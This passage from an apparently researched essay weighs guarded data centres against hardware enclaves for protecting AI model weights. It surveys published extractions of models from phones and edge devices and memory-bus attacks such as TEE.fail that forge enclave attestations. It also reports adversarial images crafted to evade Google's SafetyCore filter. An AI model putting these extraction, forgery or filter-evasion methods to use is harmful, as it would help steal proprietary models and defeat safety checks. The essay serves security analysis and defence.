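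RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible". Its researchers believed that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the equipment they wanted did not exist, and they expected AI companies to need help from national security agencies.

Supporters of enclaves can cite the same report. Confidential computing was one of only two subjects on which RAND found "overwhelming agreement" among its experts, who saw it as the strategic next step for protecting weights. RAND expected it to be a major improvement and feasible in the near term, but considered it not ready for production in mid-2024. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, promotes confidential computing as one part of a system for protecting weights, particularly those of models with dangerous capabilities. Both camps therefore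 consider enclaves useful, but they disagree about whether enclaves can replace guards.

The levels are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Some thought level 3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

### Attackers who already have the tools

The Xbox One's designers wanted an attack to cost more than about $600 per console. A similar calculation is much harder when the attacker is a state. RAND points out that states reuse the tools they develop across many operations, so one more attack costs them far less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. Thiergart and colleagues describe the level 5 attacker as comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of public knowledge and work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

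That budget is more than ten times the reported cost of training GPT-4, so it makes sense only for a model worth far more than its training cost. The draft standard's main example is a company close to automating AI research, whose model could help build its successors.

A guarded site limits how long an intruder can work. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on an American government standard that requires a response to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. CAPS0ff took about three hours to read a single C-Chip, even after the group had worked out the method.

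The owner of a guarded site also controls what leaves it. At level 4, RAND suggests using hardware to limit the data sent out each year to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. A complete copy would then take 20 years to extract, although RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might be much smaller and still useful. A customer who owns the server can get around this limit by attaching other cables or moving the machine.

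### Secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes level 5 buildings designed only to run trained models. The design splits the system into separate parts, so that a break-in to one need not expose the others. Data pass through diodes, devices that physically allow traffic in only one direction. The design also leaves out every feature the site doesn't need, and uses mathematical proofs to check that the most important components and the exchanges between parts behave as intended.

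RAND now says that companies can build such a site with proven technology. The change since 2024 seems to come largely from the designers accepting more restrictions. The earlier report assumed that a commercial model has to be available online at all times, while the new design limits connectivity, keeps the software fixed and tightly restricts physical access.

That March, Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and an outside consultant, had described similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. The site they outline runs intermittently, tolerates delays, has no networking and uses custom equipment. Few people work there, and the operators restrict what anyone can bring in. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

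Few businesses would accept those conditions for a chatbot or a coding assistant. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and calls for detailed designs and prototypes. Nobody has yet reported attacking a finished site, so RAND's confidence rests on the soundness of the design and the individual technologies. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make level 5 available to AI companies by 2028 or 2029, and say planning has to start now because buildings and chips take years.

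### From guarded buildings to customers' hardware

RAND wrote its recommendations for AI companies' own systems, so applying them to consumer devices requires inference. Even at level 2, RAND says companies should store weights only on servers and never on local devices. It was probably thinking of employees' laptops, but the rule would also exclude a customer's phone. Nobody guards a phone in its owner's home, inspects it for drill holes or makes sure a second person is present when the owner opens it. If a model needs even level 3 protection, RAND's recommendations imply that the company that owns it shouldn't put it on consumer devices.

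This conclusion applies to few of the models on phones today. The 2024 report excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, and the frontier models it covers take up terabytes, far too much for a phone.

Servers on a customer's premises are harder to protect. Even excellent guards at a bank or a defence ministry are unlikely to stop their employer from opening the server.

RAND nevertheless expected companies to run level 5 models on customers' premises, using a new kind of device based on the hardware security module. Organisations keep their most sensitive cryptographic keys in these modules, which use a key on request but never output it. The AI version would hold the weights inside a tamperproof enclosure. It would answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but would have no function for exporting the weights. RAND's precedent was the root certificate authorities, whose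 private keys underpin secure web connections and stay secret even though the authorities have to use them. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI.

### Showing tampering and responding to it

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes an enclosure with a different main purpose, which is to let AI developers prove what they are doing with their chips, for example under an international agreement, without revealing trade secrets. A small processor that outsiders can audit would monitor each AI chip and check that the chip follows the agreed rules. The enclosure would stop the chip's owner from interfering with that processor.

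*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the enclosure also contains the AI chip's memory and other components. If that enclosure kept the owner from reaching the monitoring processor, it would also keep the owner from reaching the weights in that memory.

A tamper-evident casing shows afterwards that someone has opened it. It deters people who are afraid of being caught, provided that somebody inspects it. Petrie and Aarne think this can be enough to verify an agreement, because a developer would have to tamper with a large number of chips and could hardly hide it. The casing protects weights much less well, because a thief has to open only one and may have copied the model by the time an inspector finds the damage.

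A tamper-responding casing reacts during the intrusion by erasing the keys and other secrets, permanently disabling the chip, or both. To protect weights, it should erase all the secrets, including the private key the chip uses to sign attestations, so that a thief can't forge them. Disabling the chip matters more to a government that wants to prevent its future misuse.

Petrie and Aarne add that the owner has to learn of the tampering, because otherwise the owner might trust the same machine again. They suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, so that the owner can investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

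A tamper-responding enclosure would make repeated attempts much less useful. The attack on the Xbox One worked about once in 10,000 tries, so it would be hopeless against an enclosure that detected each try and erased the key. Attackers could still buy spare units and practise on them, as they could with a console, until they found a way in that the sensors missed.

### Certified modules as a precedent

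Manufacturers have used tamper-responding casings for decades to protect cryptographic processors. The American standard FIPS 140 grades these devices, and its highest level, level 4, covers the strongest physical defences. RAND asks for "Security Level 6", apparently by mistake. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the top rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although someone broke an older IBM model.

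As with the arcade chips, successful attackers may have kept quiet, and manufacturers publish little about their defences. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate. If they are right, even those enclosures would fall short of level 5 without guards.

### Heat, cables, repairs and false alarms

An AI accelerator is much harder to enclose than a cryptographic processor. An NVIDIA B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and the casing has to let that heat out without letting a tool in. Air cooling needs openings, while liquid cooling needs either pipes through the wall or a way to pass heat across it.

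Accelerators also exchange huge amounts of data, and any data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that for NVIDIA's H100, encrypting the links between chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own, and encrypting all traffic between a chip and its memory would take about 11%. The higher figure for memory traffic is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

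A bigger casing, around a whole rack for example, would need less redesign of the individual chips and keep more of the cables inside. But it would also contain more parts that can fail, and for security the owner would prefer never to open it. Suppose that each chip has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. In a rack of 72 chips, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99<sup>72</sup> ≈ 52%

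The manufacturer could include spare chips and let the rack keep working after a few failures. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in NVIDIA's racks, where the chips connect through a central hub, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. A large casing also gives an attacker more surface to search for a weak spot, and a successful break-in gives him access to more chips.

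False alarms would also be a problem at scale, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. If each casing gave one false alarm every ten years, a site with 10,000 of them would have nearly three a day. If the casing only erases keys, the model's owner could inspect the machine and send new keys. But a chip that permanently disables itself would have to be replaced, so operators would be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive.

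According to O'Gara and colleagues, nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on high-performance AI chips, and much of the research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. They add that outside researchers may struggle to run such tests without the chip designers' help. Meanwhile, some of the laboratory equipment used to attack chips is getting cheaper.

### The price of stronger protection

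Nobody has published a reliable price for an enclosed AI server. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with strong support from the top. They estimate that chips with built-in protection would replace the others in frontier development about four to eight years after a manufacturer starts work on them. Casings fitted to existing chips could arrive sooner.

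Guarded sites have a different drawback, because they exclude many of the customers who want local models. A hospital that can't send its records to Google can't send them to a guarded inference site either, unless the law treats the two differently. A car that has to work in a tunnel can't rely on a remote site because it may lose its connection.

Keeping the weights on a guarded site still leaves them exposed to the people who work there. RAND's experts put the chance of gaining access through bribery at 60–80% for the most capable criminal groups and over 80% for the top state operations. These figures are for an average technology company with only basic security, and RAND's higher security levels add background checks, monitoring and rules against working alone. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

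An AI company's own data centre does not offer level 5 protection today either. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. A company deciding where to run its model this year is therefore comparing a customer's enclave with its own imperfectly guarded data centre.

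Supporters of guarded sites can argue that the models that most need guarding may not be for sale. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI automates research, the most advanced models will produce more value through use inside the companies that make them than through customers. The owner of such a model would lose few sales by keeping it in one building. This argument does not apply to a model like Gemini, which Google already sells for use in other companies' buildings.

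## How models have actually been taken from phones and edge devices

Researchers who have taken models from phones mostly didn't need to attack the hardware, which is what enclaves and tamper-responding enclosures are meant to guard against. They found the model either as an ordinary file inside an app or already decrypted in the phone's memory while the app was using it. A stronger chip would not have prevented these extractions unless the developers had also used its protections.

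Researchers have also made physical attacks on a computer hosting an Intel accelerator, on Tesla's Autopilot computer and on NVIDIA's Jetson boards. Only the Intel work produced complete, working copies of models.

### Unencrypted models in Android apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found that 1,468 of them ran machine-learning models on the phone. The models did tasks such as recognising faces, reading identity cards and checking that the camera is pointing at a live person and not a photograph (liveness detection). In 602 of these apps (41%), the developers had not encrypted the models at all. Anyone who downloaded one of the 602 could unpack it and copy the model, much as the owner of The Gladiator could copy its chips with an ordinary reader.

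The researchers identified encrypted files by measuring how random their contents looked. Good encryption makes data look random, with close to the maximum of 8 bits of information per byte. Most unencrypted models scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and they set the threshold for encryption at 7.99. They did not count other kinds of disguise as protection. For example, scrambling the descriptive text inside a model makes the model harder to understand, but a thief can still run it.

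Only 26% of the machine-learning apps on Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores. Many Chinese developers licensed their models from specialist suppliers such as SenseTime, and more than 79% of the apps that used SenseTime's software had encrypted models. A supplier that sells one model to hundreds of customers has more to lose from a stolen copy than a developer who built a model for a single app. It can also build encryption into the software it sells.

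### Encrypted models that apps had to decrypt

The other 866 apps encrypted their models in storage, but each had to decrypt its model before running it. Sun and colleagues installed some of these apps on their own phones and looked for the decrypted models in memory. They kept their tools simple to represent an attacker with some knowledge but no exceptional skill.

The researchers selected 82 apps but could get the machine-learning feature to run in only 29. Some of the others were Chinese banking and loan apps that required a local phone number or bank account, which would not have stopped a thief in China. They recovered models from 18 of the 29 apps, or 62%, although their paper says 66%.

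That rate may not apply to all 866 apps. Sun and colleagues favoured apps with widely used models and dropped some that their tools would not work on. The dropped apps may have been better protected than the rest. But the researchers attributed the 11 failures to the limits of their own simple tools, so a more skilled attacker might have recovered some of those models.

The 18 successful extractions affected many more apps, because developers often use the same models. A thief had to extract a shared model only once, as with the key that every original Xbox contained. The researchers counted 347 apps that used these models with the same protection, about two-fifths of all the apps that encrypted their models. One liveness-detection model appeared in 81 apps.

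A few developers had taken extra precautions. One app encrypted each of its models, bundled them and encrypted the bundle. Another also encrypted the code that decrypted and ran its model. A malware detector left its model unencrypted but hid the list of more than a thousand app features that the model used, so that a thief would not know what input to give it. Sun and colleagues got past all three precautions, because each app had to undo its own before it could use the model. Of the 15 extracted models they describe in detail, 12 remained in memory, unencrypted, after the app had finished using them.

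None of those 15 models was larger than 20 megabytes, but even small models can be expensive. Face++, another supplier, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence to run its software offline on any number of devices. Sun and colleagues estimated that developing a model from scratch would cost about $770,000, nearly all for engineers' salaries. They also found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence. Twelve companies shared one of these licences, which suggests that some developers were already using models they had not paid for.

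The researchers told 12 large vendors about the leaks, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak. Another was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely. A third thought malicious users might eventually get some of the model data but would not be able to make practical use of it. That was optimistic, since more than 81% of the apps in the study contained models that an attacker could use directly.

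Moving the models into an enclave would have been difficult at the time. More than half of the machine-learning apps used the phone's graphics chip to run their models faster, and phone enclaves could not easily use that chip.

### Apps on Google Play in 2025

Five years later, *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's widely used format for phones. The apps contained 1,345 unencrypted models and only 21 encrypted ones. The researchers copied all the unencrypted models and recovered 19 of the encrypted ones from memory. The method that Sun and colleagues had used recovered seven of the same 21.

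Fewer than 2% of the models were encrypted. This is weak evidence that developers had almost given up on protection since 2020, because the two studies are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues looked at one format in one app store and identified models partly by file name. When Sun and colleagues checked 100 apps by hand, 24 did not follow any clear naming convention, so Huang's search could have missed encrypted models with unusual names.

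The older method's poor result suggests that encrypting models made them somewhat harder to take. The method failed partly because it did not recognise the decryption routines in some apps. Huang and colleagues improved it and recovered most of the models it had missed, but 21 models are too few to establish a reliable success rate. They describe five apps in detail, two of which encrypted their models, and extraction took about a minute or less in each case.

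The researchers wanted to help app stores protect models with watermarks. A watermark is a hidden behaviour that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy, such as a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain small mark. The researchers had to extract each model before they could add a watermark. They put watermarked models back into 327 of the 403 apps (81%) without breaking the apps. This is lower than their extraction rate because some apps would not run after the change.

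Huang and colleagues turned to watermarks because they think theft from a phone cannot be prevented without protection built into the system, such as an enclave. They found that few mobile products used enclaves for this purpose, and that supporting models from many developers would be complicated. A watermark may help the owner prove where a competitor's model came from, but it does not keep the weights secret.

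### SafetyCore

Even Google, which has the expertise to protect models that small developers may lack, left at least one of its own unencrypted. In November 2024 it introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that checks images for sensitive content such as nudity. It runs on the phone so that users do not have to send private pictures to a server. Google Messages uses it to blur explicit images and display a warning.

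In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) examined the service on a Google Pixel 6. They found the model unencrypted among the files that the service had downloaded. Its weights had been rounded to small whole numbers to make the model run faster, but the file also contained the information needed to convert them back into close approximations of the originals. The researchers saw no significant difference between the reconstructed model and Google's.

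Guyomard and colleagues then used their copy to find small changes to an image that would make the filter misclassify it. An attacker could use such changes to get an explicit image past the filter, or to make the filter blur a harmless one. Sun and colleagues had warned that thieves could use stolen face-recognition models to fool the identity checks in banking apps, but they had not tried it. Guyomard and colleagues showed that this kind of attack works on a service Google had already released.

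The attack also makes the theft of even a small model more serious. A competitor would probably pay little for SafetyCore's weights, since many companies can train an image filter. But the filter works only if people cannot easily find images that defeat it, and having the weights makes those images much easier to find.

Google may have decided that this model was not worth hiding. If so, the case does not show how well a Pixel can protect a model when Google wants it to. Guyomard and colleagues argue that encrypting the file would not have been enough, because someone with full control of a phone's software can capture the model as the phone loads it. They did not need to do this with SafetyCore, but the two app studies had already done it with other models.

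### Core ML and the vendors' language models

Apple's optional Core ML encryption protects the model file inside an app and in the phone's storage, so copying the file, which would have worked on the 602 unprotected Android apps, does not yield a usable model. The encryption does not protect the decrypted model in memory, where researchers captured models that Android apps had stored encrypted. The main difference is that Apple's operating system manages the key and decrypts the model, whereas on Android the researchers often found that the app or a supplier's software did this. A thief would probably need control of the iPhone's system software to reach the decrypted model, and Apple's boot chain is meant to prevent that.

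None of the three Android studies tested Apple's protection for Core ML models. Sun and colleagues looked only at Android apps, Huang and colleagues at a Google format, and Guyomard and colleagues at a Google service, so their success rates should not be applied to Core ML. Even if Apple's protection is much stronger, it does little for a developer who also puts the same model in an unprotected Android app, because a thief will choose the Android version.

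These studies also do not show how well Apple and Google protect the language models they supply with their phones. Nearly all the models the researchers took came from app developers or their suppliers, and most processed images. SafetyCore came from Google, but it is an image classifier, and Google may protect a more valuable language model differently.

A language model usually comes with supporting files, such as standing instructions and safety rules, which may be encrypted separately from the weights. Someone who decrypts those files learns how the company wants the model to behave, but has not necessarily obtained the model. To establish that the weights were taken, a report would have to describe the weights themselves, and ideally show that the copy produces the same output as the original.

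### The Intel Neural Compute Stick

*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021), the oldest of the three hardware cases, studied Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, an accelerator that plugs into a small host computer. The host loads the model and passes it to the stick. The researchers attacked the host, a cheap single-board computer called a Raspberry Pi, and did not touch the chip that ran the model. They needed physical access to the host for a cold-boot attack, which works because chilled memory keeps its contents briefly after losing power.

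They tried this on six small image-recognition models, 100 times each, and recovered the complete architecture every time. The recovered weights had an error rate of 0.04%, and the copies lost at most 0.5% of the original models' accuracy. A few copies were slightly more accurate than the originals.

At the much higher error rates reported by earlier cold-boot researchers, the copied models lost up to 70% of their accuracy. Won and colleagues usually brought the loss below 10% by training the copies on the original model's answers, without needing the original training data. Starting again with only the recovered architecture generally gave much worse results, so even the damaged weights were useful.

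No enclave was in use. Encrypting the model with Intel's software did not prevent the attack, because the host had to decrypt the model before loading it. When the researchers reported the problem, Intel recommended running sensitive models in an enclave. Won and colleagues replied that the low-cost computers people use with the stick do not always have one.

### Tesla's Autopilot computer

In December 2023, a team from the Technische Universität Berlin described an attack on the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driving assistant. According to CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the abstract of their conference talk, they used fault injection to gain full control of the system, which let them extract code, user data and several cryptographic keys, including one that identifies the individual computer to Tesla. The abstract does not list model weights among the extracted data.

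Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024), a summary from a company that sells test equipment, adds that the team had the computer itself, from a recent car. It reports that they obtained some of Tesla's proprietary material, but that encryption prevented them from accessing part of the data. Neither account supports the conclusion that this material included the driving models, so there is no recovered model whose accuracy anyone could measure. Keysight also found it surprising that such a sensitive chip had no protection against fault injection.

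Tesla's next computer, introduced in 2023, made the weights harder to extract. According to *Glitching AP4*, the slides of a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, the car downloads the weights in encrypted form and decrypts them only in secure memory belonging to the processor that runs the neural networks. The decrypted weights never leave that memory. It serves a similar purpose to an enclave, though the slides do not use that term.

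As before, the researchers had physical access to the computer and used fault injection. They list the key that encrypts the weights among the things an attacker can extract, but say the chip's root key and another important key "seem to be safe". Someone with the weight key and the encrypted file should be able to decrypt the model elsewhere, without reading the secure memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues warn that the attack threatens Tesla's weights in particular. However, they do not report having decrypted a model, so the public evidence shows only that the key was exposed.

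Some older Autopilot computers have a flaw that Tesla cannot repair. CCC's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes a talk by a researcher who started with a headset whose manufacturer was shutting down the servers needed to activate it. The researcher found the flaw in the boot ROM of the headset's processor, NVIDIA's Tegra X2. Tesla used the same processor in Autopilot hardware 2 and 2.5, and the flaw can be exploited there too.

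As with the Nintendo Switch, the flaw is in the USB recovery mode of an NVIDIA boot ROM, and it gives an attacker the highest level of control. The talk's description does not claim that anyone took Tesla's models this way.

### NVIDIA's Jetson boards

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from normally operating GPUs in the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, two small NVIDIA computers for running neural networks in edge devices. They assumed that the attacker could open the device and measure its electromagnetic signals while it processed many inputs. The attacker also had to know the model's architecture and have an identical board to study beforehand, much as CAPS0ff had spare chips.

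*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, lists the ability to choose the model's inputs as a further requirement. In the original study, the attacker needed this ability only on the Orin Nano, which stored the model's weights as 8-bit numbers. On the older Jetson Nano, which used 16-bit numbers, the attacker only had to know the inputs.

The researchers used a version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network with millions of parameters (the weights and a smaller set of added constants). They recovered 9,564 parameters from its first two layers on the Jetson Nano and 316 from its first layer on the Orin Nano. The recovered values were exactly correct but made up well under 1% of the network, so the researchers had no working copy to test for accuracy. They had also filled the Jetson Nano's network with random weights instead of training it, which was a reasonable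 way to test the method, but they did not take any part of a commercial model.

Horvath and colleagues could not extract a whole model with the computing power they had, though they thought a well-funded company or state could. On the Orin Nano, the difficulty rose sharply after the first layer. There, the attacker could test one 8-bit weight at a time, which has 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible values. In later layers the chip combined four weights in each step, so the attacker had to guess all four together:

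2<sup>8 × 4</sup> = 2<sup>32</sup> ≈ 4.3 billion

The researchers proposed ways around this but had not established whether the most efficient one would work in practice. Size would also be a problem, since a language model with a billion weights has about 100,000 times as many as they recovered from the Jetson Nano. The researchers expected an attack on a large data-centre GPU to be possible but more expensive, because the attacker might have to measure many parts of the chip at once.

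Earlier researchers had taken weights from microcontrollers and programmable chips by measuring their power use or electromagnetic signals, but Horvath and colleagues knew of no one who had done so with a GPU. A GPU is harder to measure because it performs many calculations at once. Their result is incomplete, but it shows that a GPU's complexity does not by itself hide the weights.

The networks ran on the boards' ordinary GPUs, outside any enclave. Memory encryption alone would not have prevented the attack, because the signals came from the processor as it computed with the decrypted weights. Horvath and colleagues suggest shielding the device, or changing the order of the calculations so that an attacker cannot tell which weight is in use. NVIDIA acknowledged their findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which the owner of a model on a customer's device cannot do.

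### Little evidence about enclaves

Attackers usually did not need to defeat the hardware. Most of the models they copied in full had no encryption, and the rest were encrypted only until an app or a host computer loaded them into ordinary memory. None of the published copies came from an enclave. The closest to an exception is Tesla's newer computer, where researchers reported obtaining a key rather than a model.

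Supporters of enclaves can accept all of these results, because Sun and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Intel each treated stronger hardware protection as a remedy for the weaknesses they discussed. People who think that anyone with physical possession of a device can defeat its protections can reply that few developers use this remedy, so it has not protected many models.

As with the arcade chips, the record probably leaves out many successful thefts, as well as leaks by people who were given a copy. But the unrecorded thefts may have been just as easy. Few thieves have a reason to attack an enclave while so many models are available in ordinary files or memory, so the lack of published thefts from enclaves is not good evidence that they are secure. The ease of copying a model from an Android app is also not evidence that a well-built enclave would fail.

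## Whether enclaves hold against someone at the machine

No one has published a physical attack that extracts a model from an enclave, but academics have recovered other secrets from server enclaves in the lab. In 2025, two research groups did this with equipment that cost far less than the servers. Both attacked the connection between the processor and its memory, which did not require opening a chip. Data on this connection are outside the chip, where the enclave relies mainly on encryption to protect them.

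### Encryption that repeats itself

Most servers keep their main memory on modules that plug into slots near the processor. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending them there. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that in current Intel and AMD servers, the same data written to the same address under the same key always produce the same ciphertext, which cryptographers call deterministic encryption.

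Suppose an enclave stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address every minute, and someone records the ciphertext:

| Minute | Answer | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext that changes with every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | K7 | K7 |
| 2 | yes | K7 | D4 |
| 3 | no | W2 | M9 |
| 4 | yes | K7 | T1 |

With deterministic encryption, the observer can tell that the answers in minutes 1, 2 and 4 were the same. If he learns from another source that the first answer was yes, he can read all the others without the key. He can't make this comparison with the values in the last column.

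A cryptographic key has too many possible values to list. But software often processes a key a few bits at a time, so each step has only a few possible values, like the yes-or-no answer.

Intel (2026) acknowledges the weakness in a technical paper on memory protection. It calls this type of encryption a codebook and explains that someone who sees the ciphertext many times can build a dictionary for each 16-byte block. The encryption works best against someone who sees the ciphertext only once, as in the cold-boot attack on the host of Intel's Neural Compute Stick. Intel rates its confidentiality against physical attacks as "partial" and lists no protection against replaying old data.

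Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs changed the ciphertext with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up this protection on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Server enclaves need the extra memory to hold large models, but giving up the protection made the enclaves easier to attack.

The weights are a poor target for this kind of observation. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have 2<sup>128</sup> possible combinations, and the weights don't change while the model runs. An observer would mostly see the same meaningless ciphertext repeatedly. He would do better to look for the small secrets that protect the weights, such as the model's decryption key or the key the machine uses to sign its attestations.

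### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that targets signing keys. They tested servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 processors, both of which use DDR5, the current standard for server memory. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its ordinary software, and a customer with a server in its own building has both.

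The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, and the researchers say a computer hobbyist could do the work. Earlier researchers had estimated that observing a server's memory connection would cost about $170,000. Andrew Huang had made a similar saving on the original Xbox, but that console sent its key across the board unencrypted. On the servers, a key could be recovered even though everything was encrypted.

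On the Intel machines, the researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign a machine's attestations. Someone with this key can sign a statement that any computer is a genuine enclave. The server had Intel's highest trust status, UpToDate, so a verifier that rejected every machine with missing security updates would still have accepted the forgeries. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at a company that builds on enclaves, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that one forged statement passed even though its software measurements were nonsense.

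Chuang and colleagues also obtained the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private. All the computers that check the network's transactions share this key. The researchers extracted one machine's private key directly from its enclave and used it to get the master key. They did not use Intel's attestation key, so better protection for that key would not have stopped them.

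The AMD result was narrower. The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography program, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. Earlier attackers had used other software on the server to look for repeated values in an enclave's ciphertext. AMD had recently added a feature that hides the ciphertext from that software, but not from someone with access to the memory connection.

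They did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), an introduction to the company's enclave technology, says that a separate security processor inside the main chip signs AMD's attestations. It also notes that other researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the secret behind that key from an earlier generation of chips, which made it possible to forge attestations on those chips.

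### How this undermined NVIDIA's attestation

NVIDIA's protected mode for GPUs depends on an enclave in the server's main processor. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the mode needs a confidential virtual machine, such as the ones Intel and AMD support.

Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's evidence, they could present an attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. They tried this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without enclave protection.

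The researchers showed that an AI workload can run unprotected while the evidence indicates that it is protected. A customer who used this to deceive a key service could receive the model's key on a machine where nothing stops him from copying the decrypted weights. The researchers did not extract a key from a GPU or steal any company's weights.

OPAQUE encrypts the model's key so that only the enclave that produced the evidence can decrypt it. This wouldn't stop someone who can forge the evidence, because he could put his own public key in it and decrypt the model's key himself. Nobody seems to have publicly tried this against OPAQUE's system or against Gemini on a customer's server, and a real product may have further checks, such as a list of approved processors.

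### WireTap and Battering RAM

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that researchers at the same two universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue, had disclosed a month earlier. WireTap worked on Intel servers with DDR4, the previous memory standard. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap also recovered an attestation key with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. According to the forum post, recovering the key took under 45 minutes.

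A group led by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, developed Battering RAM and put the cost of its device at less than 50 euros. WireTap and TEE.fail only observed the memory connection, but Battering RAM interfered with it by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Intel and AMD had responded with fixes after the group published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, but Battering RAM still got secrets out of protected servers.

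*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) had already described an attack on the memory connection that inferred what a program was doing from memory addresses, which enclaves left unencrypted. The later attacks were much cheaper and recovered the keys on which attestation depends.

### "Out of scope"

Neither chip maker disputed the findings. Intel's notice to customers, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. It adds that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company "does not plan to provide mitigations" because the published threat model for its enclaves excludes physical attacks. AMD's earlier *SEV-SNP Physical Memory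 Aliasing* gave the same reason for not responding to Battering RAM.

The position makes sense for a cloud. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design assumes the company housing a server won't attack it physically but might attack it through its software. A rogue administrator or a hacker can use a software flaw to read thousands of customers' machines from a desk, whereas someone attacking the memory connection has to carry equipment to one particular server. At a Google data centre, according to the forum post, they would also have to get past armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control.

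Some people who have worked on the technology have modest expectations of it even in the cloud. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who led much of Google's effort to open its enclave firmware to inspection before she left in 2025. She thought it was a mistake to try to remove the host from the list of trusted parties, and that the technology is useful because it makes it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

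Asad and colleagues argue that TEE.fail and similar attacks "confirm rather than refute" the chip makers' decision to leave physical attacks out of their threat model. That argument holds when the host is a cloud company with guards and a reputation to protect. But when the server is in the customer's building, the decision means trusting the customer not to open the machine, and the model's owner is using the enclave because it doesn't trust the customer.

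Many blockchain networks made this mistake before AI companies faced it, by letting strangers join with their own hardware as long as it produced a valid attestation. Chuang and colleagues describe a clear gap between what the chip makers promised and how these networks used the chips. The networks had money at stake, and according to the forum post, every network that published a response either already had other controls on who could join or added some.

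According to the post, secrecy also gets weaker as more parties hold the secret, because any one of them can leak it. If a company sells its model to fifty customers who run it on their own servers, the loss of any one copy exposes the weights.

### New chips and proof of ownership

AMD has narrowed the exclusion a little. Its current firmware checks for duplicate memory addresses when a server starts and includes the result in the attestation. Asad and colleagues describe this check as a direct response to BadRAM. In December 2025 AMD also released fixes for a flaw that could let an attacker run his own code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the attack requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but that AMD addressed it anyway as an extra layer of defence.

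AMD's newest server processors may protect enclaves better against physical attacks. In its table of enclave features, AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" for the EPYC 9006 series, but it doesn't say which attacks they are meant to stop. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) reported that the first of these chips were in production and that servers using them were due in the last quarter of 2026. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the new protections, so it isn't clear whether TEE.fail would work on these machines.

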